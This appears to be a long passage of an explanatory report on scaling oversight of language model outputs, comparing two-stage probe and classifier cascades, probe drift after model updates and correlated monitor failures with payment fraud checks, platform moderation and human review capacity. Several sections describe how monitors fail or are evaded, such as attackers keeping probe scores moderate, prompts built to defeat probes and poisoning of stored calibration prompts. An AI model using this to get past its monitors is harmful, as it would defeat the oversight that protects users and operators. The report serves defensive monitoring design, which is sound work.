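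Spare capacity is expensive relative to the average cost, but ten chips are only a fifth of the fifty needed to run the second stage on every answer, so the operator keeps most of the saving. For a service whose possible harms are severe, spare capacity is probably the best first choice, with refusal for any answers that exceed it. An agent's actions can wait in a queue more easily than replies in a conversation, because nobody is reading them as they appear.

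The operator can also raise the first stage's threshold during a surge, so that only the most suspicious 8% of answers go to the second stage. This keeps the queue short but lets through some harmful answers that the second stage would normally check. The method works best when the probe's scores rank answers well, and it is least effective against an attacker who knows how to keep the score moderate.

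Faster generation adds to the load only if it leads to more answers. A service that goes from 100 to 1,000 answers per second needs ten times the capacity at both stages. It then escalates 55 cases per second on an ordinary day and 200 in a surge. Even if the number of answers stays the same, a 90-second queue is much more noticeable when the answer took half a second to write.

### A probe belongs to one model

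A model update can also cause a surge in flagged prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models without changing the probes. In the worst case, the share flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a cascade, that would multiply the second stage's load by about 15 without any change in traffic.

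The rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. A standard accuracy check would have missed this, because the probes' AUC, which measures how well they rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, never moved by more than 0.006. The update had shifted all the scores, so the ranking barely changed but the old threshold was in the wrong place.

Other updates damage the ranking itself. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports 2,520 tests on two open models. After fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular use, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory caused drops that large in only 1% to 3% of cases.

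Both problems take fairly few resources to fix. Duan compared the activations of the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts and used the differences to convert the new activations back into the form the probe expected. This repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or got back above 0.70. Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate in all nine cases of their first set by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. They also found that converting the activations often left that rate well off target, so an operator who converts the activations should also reset the threshold. The stored prompts need protection, because an attacker who made just 1% of them harmful could cause the reset probe to miss nearly everything.

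Replacing the generator is a bigger change than updating it. A service that switches from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma for speed can't simply reuse its old probe, so it has to budget for a new one. Switching to Uno should be easier because it keeps the original weights to check its drafts, so the probe can read the same activations as before. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to transform one model's activations so that a probe from another model can use them, which may eventually reduce the need for new probes.

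Someone who rents a model through a public interface usually can't access its activations. They can still build a cascade from external classifiers, which are much easier to reuse across models. If the first stage uses a tenth as much compute as the second and the escalation rate is still 5.5%, the cascade uses on average 15.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. That is almost three times as much as with a probe.

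### When both stages make the same mistake

A second opinion is worth little if it repeats the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that two safeguards fail on the same input as

$$P(\text{both fail}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where a and b are their separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. They use it for safeguards that can each block an attack alone, so that harm gets through only if all of them miss it.

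A simple cascade works the other way round, since it blocks an answer only if both stages flag it. When the first stage misses a harmful answer, the answer gets through whether or not the second stage would have caught it, so shared misses do no extra damage, but shared false alarms do. Suppose the first stage flags 5.5% of harmless answers and the second would flag 1%. If their errors are independent, the cascade blocks about 55 of 99,900 harmless answers. With a correlation of 0.3, it blocks about 735, not much better than the 999 the second stage would block by itself.

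A cascade can even outperform its best stage if the stages make independent errors. Cunningham and colleagues saw this at some settings and attribute it to the first stage removing many of the second stage's false alarms but few of its correct alarms. They warn that the advantage may disappear against attackers who look for inputs the first stage lets through.

Anthropic's results suggest that a probe and an external classifier make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two external classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, and used less compute. The team chose the weights for these averages on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

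Alfano and colleagues found that different monitors did better on different material. On long agent sessions, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a monitor, caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On single requests, the language models did better when false alarms had to be rare. The probe had the advantage of specialised training. So did a probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which had 5,377 weights and beat several much larger monitors that had not been trained for the test data. These different strengths are a good reason to combine monitors, though the results don't directly measure how often two monitors fail on the same case.

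Alotaibi and Ahmed's own measurements are less encouraging. They attacked seven kinds of safeguard on two older open models and could not show that any pair failed independently. Much of the overlap in failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. One of their probes separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts well, with an AUC of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts designed to defeat it. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder to manipulate than a model's output. That may be true of its own probe, which reads every layer and which outsiders can't inspect, but it isn't true of probes in general.

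An operator can check for shared errors by running both stages on the same test cases. Ordinary traffic is enough to measure shared false alarms, but it is nearly useless for finding what the first stage misses. If two harmful answers a day get past the first stage, a second-stage check on a random 1% of the answers it passes would include one of them about every 50 days. To measure misses, the operator therefore needs an up-to-date collection of known attacks, rerun whenever the model changes.

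## What payment fraud checks give up to meet a deadline

An operator whose second-stage monitor is too slow can make the user wait, but a bank has less freedom to delay because the shop or other bank waiting for its answer will give up if none comes. Fraud teams have therefore had to choose which checks to run before a payment arrives, which to simplify, and which payments to hold back.

Payment fraud checks usually have to finish within a fraction of a second. *Railgun* (Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues, 2021) describes software from Feedzai, a fraud detection company. In most installations, Feedzai has to score 99.9% of payments within 250 ms, and its contracts limit its slowest response times. Clients' systems usually discard answers that arrive late. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) sets a 200 ms limit for a system that spots money laundering. A bank therefore has about as long to judge a payment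 as a model writing 1,000 tokens per second takes to finish a 256-token block.

### From order to verdict

Suppose someone on a new phone uses a stored card at 3 a.m. to buy €400 headphones for delivery to a new address. The software takes the details in the request and looks up stored data about the card, such as average spending over the past year or the number of addresses used in the last six months. A model turns all this into a score. The software compares the score with a threshold, then approves the payment, blocks it or requires further proof from the customer. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) describes this sequence and notes that developers choose the threshold during testing, so applying it takes almost no time. The software also logs the outcome for later audits and for training the next model.

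Fixed rules run alongside the model, such as one that blocks a card after more than four payments in five minutes. In *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026), rules alone scored a perfect F1 on three kinds of suspicious banking session and zero on three others. The full system scored between 0.37 and 0.58 on the kinds the rules missed, but did worse than the rules on the kinds they caught. Real traffic is unlikely to divide so cleanly, but the result shows why a bank might keep both.

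### Counting recent payments

Even the five-minute rule is hard to apply exactly at high volume. To save memory, many programs keep running totals for overlapping periods that start at fixed times, say every minute. If a card makes payments at 10:00:30, 10:01:30, 10:02:30, 10:03:30 and 10:05:10, all five fall within five minutes. But the period from 10:00 to 10:05 contains only the first four, and the period from 10:01 to 10:06 contains only the last four, so the rule never fires. A fraudster who works out the schedule can time payments to avoid triggering the rule.

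Starting a new period more often makes the count more accurate but takes more computation. For a one-hour total, starting a period every five minutes means updating 12 totals with each payment, while starting one every second means updating 3,600. Gomes and colleagues tested Flink, a widely used program for processing streams of events, at 500 payments per second. It couldn't keep up when periods started ten seconds apart or less, and it met the 250 ms limit only when they started at least a minute apart.

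Railgun instead keeps the individual payments on disk and loads each one shortly before it drops out of the count. Its counts are exact, and its response time was about the same whether it counted payments over five minutes or seven days. With 50 machines, it met the limit at a million payments per second, although a 99.9% target allows 1,000 late answers every second at that volume. Gomes and colleagues didn't measure how many more frauds the exact counts would catch.

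### A test of detection and speed at eBay

In *BRIGHT*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured both detection and response time for fraud checks at eBay, where criminals often reuse a phone or a delivery address. Their model uses a graph that links each payment to its address, device, phone and account, and through those to earlier payments. A payment for headphones might look suspicious because the same address appears on last week's payment from a stolen card.

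Searching the graph during checkout is slow, so BRIGHT does most of the computation once a day. It summarises information from earlier payments about each address or device in a list of numbers, which it stores. When a payment arrives, a small network combines the stored summaries with the new details.

To test detection, Lu and colleagues used 7 million labelled eBay payments, training the models on the oldest 80% and testing them on the newest 20%. They measured average precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over levels of recall. They then timed the models on 10,000 payments. The times below are for a graphics chip, except those for the decision trees, which ran on ordinary processors.

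| Model | Average precision | Average time | 99% of payments finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no graph | 42.0% | 52 ms | 71 ms |
| Full graph model, run at checkout | 44.2% | 182 ms | 251 ms |
| Graph model with stored summaries | 44.2%, if summaries are current | 54 ms | 73 ms |

The graph improved average precision by 2.2 points. Running the whole model at checkout took more than three times as long as running the decision trees. Under a contract like Feedzai's, the whole model would miss the deadline for about 1% of payments, ten times the permitted share. With stored summaries, the graph added less than 2 ms on average. Most of the time saved came from skipping the graph search, which took 114 ms. The researchers timed that search on a sample of 0.7 million nodes, so it would probably take longer on a full-sized graph.

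The fast version does the same calculation as the full one, but it does part of it earlier and so lacks recent information. If a thief sends twenty orders to one address this afternoon, the stored summary of that address may date from last night. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that daily updates are too slow for some uses. They tested detection and speed separately, so their results don't show how many frauds the model would miss because of old summaries. An exact count of recent payments, like Railgun's, could supply some of the missing information.

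The precision figures also need adjusting for real traffic. The researchers removed many legitimate payments, so 2.3% of the test cases were fraudulent. In 2024, only about 0.015% of payments with European cards were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB). If a model caught half the frauds in the test and half its flags were correct, only about one flag in 160 would be correct at the European rate. eBay's fraud rate may be higher, but a small gain in precision matters when staff have to examine the flags.

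### Little evidence on the cost of a deadline

Most papers show that a system met its deadline, but not what else it would have caught with more time. *KONTOGRAPH* reports that 99% of decisions took at most 3.6 to 8.0 ms, depending on the run, far below its 200 ms deadline. It is fast partly because it produces detailed explanations only for payments that raise an alert, which were 98 of the 2,000 in the test. On a single machine, the security agent for banking took less than half a millisecond for 95% of its most serious cases.

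*Hybrid LSTM-Graph Neural Framework for Robust Financial Fraud Detection and Adversarial Resilience* (2026) reports a time under 100 ms per payment, but its test data came from a simulator and the software had computed the graph signals in advance. Keeping those signals current would require a different method.

A direct test would run one system on the same payments with time limits of, say, 50, 250 and 1,000 ms, and count the frauds missed at each. None of these studies did that. Lu and colleagues came closest, and their result suggests that a deadline reduces accuracy only slightly when most of the evidence exists before the payment is made. Banks may well have better figures, but publishing them would help criminals.

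### When bank transfers became instant

Banks used to bundle transfers and send them at set times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the sender's bank must restore the money to the sender's account. Most euro-area banks had to accept instant transfers from 9 January 2025 and offer to send them from 9 October 2025.

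Ten seconds is forty times Feedzai's limit, so fraud models have plenty of time. But sanctions checks also needed staff to review matches. Many banks compared the sender and recipient of every transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen, which produced a very high number of matches, most of them false. Staff couldn't examine a match within the time limit, so banks rejected the transfers, and many harmless payments failed.

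The regulation replaced this check on each transfer with a check on each customer. Each bank must screen its own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. Banks may not repeat the check during an instant transfer. Dropping the check on each transfer loses little, because whether someone is on a list doesn't depend on what they are paying for. The change applies only to asset freezes and similar bans on providing money, and banks can still check individual transfers for money laundering.

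The regulation also added a check before the ten seconds begin. When a customer enters a recipient's name and account number, the bank must check whether they match and warn the customer if they don't, though the customer can still go ahead. Customers can also set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per payment, which limits the possible loss without any analysis.

Fraud had already grown along with instant transfers. The EBA and ECB found that between early 2022 and late 2024, the number of instant transfers rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the fraud rate per transfer rose by about 39%. But the average fraudulent transfer got smaller, and the money lost to fraud grew by 59% while the total amount sent grew by 74%, so the fraud rate by value fell by about 9%. These figures leave out eight EU countries and end before banks had to offer instant sending, so they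 can't show whether the regulation increased or reduced fraud.

### Holding back the suspicious payments

The UK lets banks delay suspicious payments. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require the money to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since an amendment in 2024, the sender's bank may take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the customer. The government describes this as an extra 72 hours, though a weekend can make it longer. By the end of the next business day, the bank must establish its grounds for suspicion and must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons, and anything it needs from them. It may hold the payment only as long as its enquiries require.

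The extra time is useful because many frauds now involve the real customer. In 2024, criminals tricked the payer in 71% of fraudulent European credit transfers, according to the EBA and ECB. In these cases the password and device are genuine, so the software has less evidence of fraud, but a phone call might reveal the scam. According to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, the delay is meant to help banks "break the spell" of the fraudster.

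British figures from before and after the change appear to conflict. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), carried out for the Payment Systems Regulator, found that losses from scams in which people send the money themselves fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, on the UK's instant payment system. It compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to June 2025. But UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses from such scams rose 19% from 2024 to 2025.

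Frontier and UK Finance use different starting years and date scams differently. According to the PSR, Frontier uses the date of the payment, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closes the claim. In estimating losses, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which makes the periods comparable but leaves out scams that take longer to discover. Frontier also found signs that some fraud had moved to international payments, which the reimbursement rules don't cover.

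Neither figure isolates the effect of delaying payments. Frontier attributes the fall in scam rates mainly to a rule introduced in October 2024 that requires banks to reimburse most victims. Rates fell most at the banks where they had been highest before the rule, which fits that explanation.

### Using the same methods on text

A text monitor can also do some of its work early, by reading the prompt before the answer begins. An operator could also summarise each account's earlier conversations overnight, much as eBay summarises addresses. An innocent-looking chemistry question might deserve more attention after ten related ones. As at eBay, the summary would miss whatever the user did today. A big difference from eBay is that the most important evidence, the answer, doesn't exist until the model writes it.

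Customer checks are harder for operators of language models to copy from payment firms. Sanctions screening works because there is a definite list to check people against, but no list exists of people who will misuse a language model. An operator could verify that an account belongs to a biology laboratory and allow it to ask more technical questions. But someone could steal the account, and an agent can delete the wrong files even when the user is honest. Customer checks can help an operator decide how closely to monitor an account, but the operator still has to monitor the output.

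Delaying only suspicious cases suits agents best, since their actions can wait more easily than chat replies. A bank transfer ordered on Monday is usually still useful on Thursday, and so are many agent actions, such as deleting old backups. An operator that delays an agent's actions could also adopt the UK's conditions by requiring a reason for each delay, limiting its length and telling the user about it. The operator also has to decide what happens when time runs out. An unconfirmed EU transfer goes back to the sender, whereas Microsoft's filter lets the request complete unfiltered.

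### Where the comparison breaks down

Money gives a bank a way to set its threshold. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of stopping a genuine payment, including the annoyance to the customer. Stopping the payment is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}$$

If stopping a genuine payment costs £5, the bank should stop a £500 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 1%, but a £20 payment only when it is above 20%. This calculation leaves out harm beyond the lost money. Frontier reports that 85% of victims of these scams suffer long-term effects, which a refund may not cure.

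The formula works for an agent that issues refunds, because a mistaken refund has a price. It is much less useful for weapons instructions. There is no agreed figure for L, and if L were ten million times c, the formula would block any answer with more than about a one in ten million chance of causing harm. No monitor discussed here can estimate probabilities that small. Operators usually have to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and then catch as many harmful answers as they can within that limit.

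Banks also find out about many of their mistakes, which gives them a steady supply of new examples of fraud. At eBay, a payment counts as fraudulent if the customer disputes it as unauthorised, and Lu and colleagues use those disputes to train and test their model. For scams where people send the money themselves, UK banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35, according to the PSR (2026). But the victim may take months to notice and make a claim, and a bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

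Some mistakes by language models are discovered in the same way. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably complain. But someone who asks for help making a weapon and gets it has no reason to report the answer. The victim of a fraudulent email may tell their bank, but neither is likely to know which model wrote it. For harms like these, a lack of complaints is almost no evidence that the monitor works, so the operator has to pay people to attack the monitor and find out what it misses.

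## How content moderation systems cover very large volumes

A bank can run its fraud model on every payment, but a large video or advertising platform receives far more material than it can afford to examine thoroughly. The share that gets a thorough verdict is the platform's coverage. If the budget allows B thorough checks, V new items arrive, and each verdict settles k items on average, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{kB}{V}$$

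The number k is above 1 when the same advertisement or video arrives many times and one verdict applies to all the copies. If V grows tenfold and the budget stays the same, coverage falls to a tenth unless k rises.

How much harm a platform catches also depends on which items it reviews. Reviewing a random 1% of items finds about 1% of the harmful ones, while reviewing a well-chosen 1% may find most of them.

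### From a million posts to ten thousand

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and can pay for a large model to read 10,000 of them. With invented numbers, its software might choose them like this:

1. It filters by simple features, such as the age of the account or a resemblance to past violations, and drops posts that look harmless. This leaves 200,000.
2. It removes near-duplicates. A small network turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar posts, and the software keeps one post from each tight group. This leaves 120,000.
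3. It reuses earlier verdicts. If 40,000 of these posts match ones the large model judged on previous days, they get the same verdict, and 80,000 remain.
4. It takes a random sample of 1,000 from the original million, including posts the filter dropped, to find out what the filter misses.
5. It ranks the 80,000 by likely harm and reach, and takes the top 9,000. A post with a 5% chance of breaking the rules and 100,000 expected views comes before one with a 50% chance and 100 views, because it would cause 5,000 harmful views on average instead of 50.
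6. It sends the 10,000 selected posts to the large model and applies each verdict to the copies.

About 71,000 posts that looked suspicious still get no thorough check. If the platform grew tenfold on the same budget, that number would rise to about 791,000.

### Google's advertisement review

Google was using most of these steps by early 2024. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for finding sexual content in image advertisements, ideally before the ads ran. Running a large model on every image would have cost too much, as would paying people to label enough images to train a small one.

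The software selected candidate images that were similar to known violations, came from accounts with past violations, or were rated risky by older models. The older models didn't need to be as precise as they would for final decisions, because a wrong pick only led to one extra review. The software then dropped inactive ads, repeats, and images the large model had already seen, and sampled the rest to represent as many different groups of images as possible.

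Policy experts wrote and tested yes-or-no questions for the large model, and the team then tuned the prompt further on labelled examples. After each round, the software copied the model's labels to near-identical images and used all the newly labelled images to search for the next candidates.

The pipeline reduced 30 days of images, 400 million in total, to about 400,000 reviews, or one per thousand images. Copying the verdicts doubled the number of ads labelled as violations, so k was about 2 for those ads.

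The baseline was an older model that wasn't a large language model. The new pipeline flagged roughly twice as many images with higher precision (a larger share of its flags were correct), so it must have caught at least about twice as many violations. This supports the paper's claim of twice the recall. But the paper doesn't give either system's recall, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. In use, the pipeline helped remove more than 15% of the violating impressions (single showings of an ad) for this policy.

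The thousandfold saving counts only the large model's reviews. Comparing hundreds of millions of images with known violations also takes computing power, and the paper doesn't report how much.

The results cover one policy and one type of ad. Qiao and colleagues were already extending the method to other policies and to video, text and the web pages that ads link to. Later that year, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues used language models to understand advertisers' content (*Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, 2024).

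### TikTok's video cascade

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage cascade that TikTok built for video. People or clustering software select high-risk videos as "seeds". The first stage compares each new video with these seeds and passes any that resemble one to the second stage. The first stage needs no labelled training data, and the platform can look for a new kind of violation by adding seeds.

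The second stage is LLaVA, an open model that combines an image encoder with a language model of about 7 billion weights. The TikTok team trained it further on 300,000 examples: one third general questions about images, one third video descriptions, and one third moderation decisions. It answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, and the software turns the model's raw scores for the two answers, $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, into a probability:

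$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability of a violation is 73%. The operator can then set a threshold anywhere.

The team tested the second stage on 50,000 videos labeled by human annotators. The table gives each model's F1 at its best threshold, and its AUC.

| Model | Highest F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Older video classifier | 36.8% | 0.65 |
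| LLaVA, no further training | 31.3% | 0.59 |
| LLaVA, further trained on video descriptions | 36.7% | 0.66 |
| LLaVA, trained for moderation | 61.3% | 0.88 |

Without moderation training, the large model was no better than the older classifier it was meant to replace. After training on 2% as much human-labelled data as the classifier used, its F1 was 66.5% higher than the classifier's.

All 50,000 test videos came from those the first stage passed on, so the F1 scores leave out every violation the first stage dropped. The comparison may also favour the new model, because the team trained it on videos selected the same way.

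A live test on 12 kinds of violation gives better evidence about the whole system. The system acted on 41% more videos on average (22% to 66%, depending on the violation), and its precision rose by 19%. If both are relative increases over the same baseline, the number of correct actions rose by about 68%. Recall would have risen by the same proportion, though again from an unknown level. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage can still miss violations.

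The cost figures are slightly inconsistent. The first stage removed 97.5% of the traffic, so by the cascade cost formula the system should cost at least 2.5% as much as running the large model on everything. The paper's abstract gives 1.5% without showing a calculation. The videos passed to the large model may have been shorter than average. Even at 2.5%, the system reduces the cost by a factor of about 40.

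### Checking chat as people send it

Platforms can hold an advertisement for review, but people in a conversation expect their messages to arrive immediately. For this reason, Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, handles text and voice differently. The figures that follow come from the company.

Roblox (2025) reports that its users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or about 71,000 per second. Its text filters handle more than 750,000 requests per second, since several models may check the same message. The filter for personal information alone handles 370,000 requests per second at peak, about five times the average message rate, so Roblox has to pay for far more capacity than the average rate would require. It quadrupled its hardware's capacity by moving this filter to graphics chips and compressing large models into smaller ones, among other changes.

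The text filters block a message within milliseconds, before anyone else sees it. Voice is harder to moderate because other players hear the words as someone speaks them. Roblox's voice classifier returns a result within 15 seconds, and the system then warns the speaker or, after repeated violations, suspends their access to voice chat. In 15 seconds, a person speaking at an ordinary pace can say nearly 40 words, while a generator writing 1,000 tokens per second would produce 15,000 tokens.

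Roblox's voice safety system was handling 10,000 requests per second at peak by June 2026, according to *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). The version that Roblox gives away to other companies catches 61% of violations at a false positive rate of 1%.

Until recently, Roblox checked text with fixed rules and small specialised models. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a third layer, in which very large models judge the messages the small ones are unsure about. Roblox reports that missed attempts to share or request personal information became 20 times rarer. The announcement doesn't give the share of messages that reach the large models or how long those messages wait. These figures matter because it also describes extremely large models as unable to work in real time. The delivery company DoorDash uses a similar system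 for its live chat. Pereira (2026), in *SafeChat*, credits it with fewer safety incidents and shorter delays than sending everything to a language model.

Roblox estimates that checking chat by hand would take hundreds of thousands of moderators. Its staff instead handle appeals, complex investigations and unusual cases, and label examples to train the models. Several people label the same examples, and if they agree less than 80% of the time, Roblox reconsiders the policy or the moderators' training.

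In an earlier filing with California's attorney general, Roblox reported that its tools had checked every one of about 282 billion items and that 0.0054% were flagged. The filing doesn't show how much this quick check missed. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examined about 2 million messages from four games and found that the filters often missed harm that built up over several messages. They recorded the messages in 2024 and 2025, before Roblox announced the third layer.

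Coverage can also differ by language. Roblox catches up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chat but still lacks effective tools for Arabic, according to Al Shouk (2026) in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*. Roblox chat is off in the United Arab Emirates.

### What platforms report about their errors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format, which makes the figures easier to compare across platforms.

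Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures of the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025. These are some of them:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
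| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, as Facebook's figures show. If 100 of a million posts break the rules and a system removes 52 of them along with two harmless posts, its recall is only 52%. Its accuracy still rounds to 100%, because it classified 999,950 posts correctly.

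The platforms probably don't all measure the same thing, since YouTube is unlikely to catch almost every bad advertisement but almost no bad videos. Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube reported about 30 million decisions on users' content that it made on its own initiative under its own rules, while the database contained about 170,000 such decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated.

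TikTok's reports show automation expanding, but they don't settle whether its error rate rose:

- In the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy.
- In the second half, it reported about 112 million removals, counting comments for the first time. Automated systems handled 93.8% of them and were right 97.6% of the time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.
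- In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 41% fewer than in October 2024, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*.

The drop from 99.2% to 97.6% may come entirely from adding comments or measuring differently. The number of mistakes is easier to interpret. If 2.4% of the automated removals in the second half of 2025 were wrong, that is about 2.5 million wrongful removals.

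Appeals also reveal mistakes, but only among the decisions people contest. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* puts this at about 30% of the decisions users challenged. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave something up. Neither the 30% nor the 59% figure separates automated decisions from human ones, and people are more likely to pursue a case they think they can win.

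In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy uses an example from Meta to show why error rates are hard to measure. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat. Since actions had also doubled, the error rate may have changed little. To measure that rate, someone has to judge a random sample of the decisions. To measure recall, they also have to judge a sample of everything the platform left up.

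### What carries over to generated text

Reusing verdicts helps much less with generated text than with advertisements. An ad image is the same for everyone who sees it, but a language model usually writes a new reply each time, so k is close to 1. If a service grows from 100,000 to a million answers a day and can still run only 5,000 thorough checks a day, its coverage falls from 5% to 0.5%, and reusing verdicts will recover little of the loss.

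Near-matches are also riskier in text. An agent's command to delete a project's temporary files may differ by one word from a command to delete the whole project, and the two commands' embeddings could be very close. An operator can safely reuse a verdict for an exact copy of a stored answer to a common question, but reusing one for an identical command isn't always safe, because the folder the command acts on may contain different files the next time.

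Similarity is more useful for choosing what to check. Users' prompts probably repeat more than replies do, since people share wording that gets past a model's safeguards. An operator could keep a bank of known attacks, like TikTok's seed videos, and send any prompt that resembles one of them to a larger monitor. The operator can add a new attack on the day someone finds it. This would miss attacks unlike any in the bank, so it works best alongside a probe or small classifier that checks everything.

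Random sampling works for common problems but not for rare ones. If a video platform's filter drops 975,000 videos from review and 2,000 of them break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 20, enough for a rough estimate of how many violations the filter misses. The harmful answers that get past a language model's first-stage monitor are usually far too rare for this, so the operator has to rely on tests with known attacks.

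Ranking by reach does not directly apply to private conversations, where a reply normally has one reader. A platform can also check a post after publishing it and still prevent most of the views, whereas dangerous instructions in a reply may do harm the first time someone reads them. For agents, the operator can instead rank actions by how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them. An email to 10,000 customers should have priority for a thorough check over a draft that stays in a folder.

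## How many flagged cases people can review

Some cases still need a person to judge them after all the automatic checks have run. Review capacity is the number of cases human reviewers can judge properly in a given time. It depends on staffing, training and reading speed, so buying faster chips doesn't raise it.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and its monitors send 0.05% of them to people. That makes 5,000 cases. At five minutes each, they take about 417 hours, or 60 reviewers working seven hours a day. With V exchanges a day, a share f sent to people, m minutes per case and h working hours per reviewer, the formula is

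$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{V f m}{60\,h}$$

If the service grows to 40 million exchanges a day, it needs about 240 reviewers at work each day. The number of employees has to be higher, because the service runs all week and each person works five days. Keeping 60 reviewers at work every day, for example, takes 84 employees, before allowing for holidays.

A faster generator can also make each case longer, which increases m. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer reads about 1,600 tokens in five minutes. A model writing 1,000 tokens per second produces that much in 1.6 seconds. In three minutes, an agent using it can produce more than a hundred times as much text as the reviewer can read in five.

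OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents escalates less than this example assumes. It covered tens of millions of sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is at most one in 10,000, or about seven a day, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. A public service would probably see more misuse.

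If volume quadruples and the team stays at 60, the operator has these options:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend less time on each case | 75 seconds instead of five minutes |
| Flag less | 0.0125% of exchanges go to people instead of 0.05% |
| Let cases wait | The backlog grows by 15,000 cases a day |

When reviewers have less time per case, they find only the more obvious problems. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising AI, argues that people could understand most of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on each. It therefore treats oversight as a budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem reviewers can detect. In 75 seconds, a reviewer may notice that an agent deleted a database but will probably miss a security hole in a long code change.

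### What flagging less costs

Flagging less lowers recall, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Assume that a monitor's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for harmless cases and another for harmful ones, with the same spread and with means three standard deviations apart. Recall is then

$$R = \Phi(3 - z_F)$$

where $z_F$ is the threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless mean, that a share F of harmless cases exceeds. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

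| False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.25% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.05% | 39% |
| 0.0125% | 25% |

This is an illustration, and real scores may behave quite differently, particularly at the lowest rates, where everything depends on a few extreme cases.

Suppose a service with 100 harmful cases a day grows fourfold and cuts its false positive rate from 1% to 0.25% to keep the number of flags steady. It used to catch 75 and miss 25. Now it has 400 harmful cases, catches about 231 and misses 169. The number of misses has risen almost sevenfold, though the service may seem to be improving because reviewers are finding more harmful cases than before.

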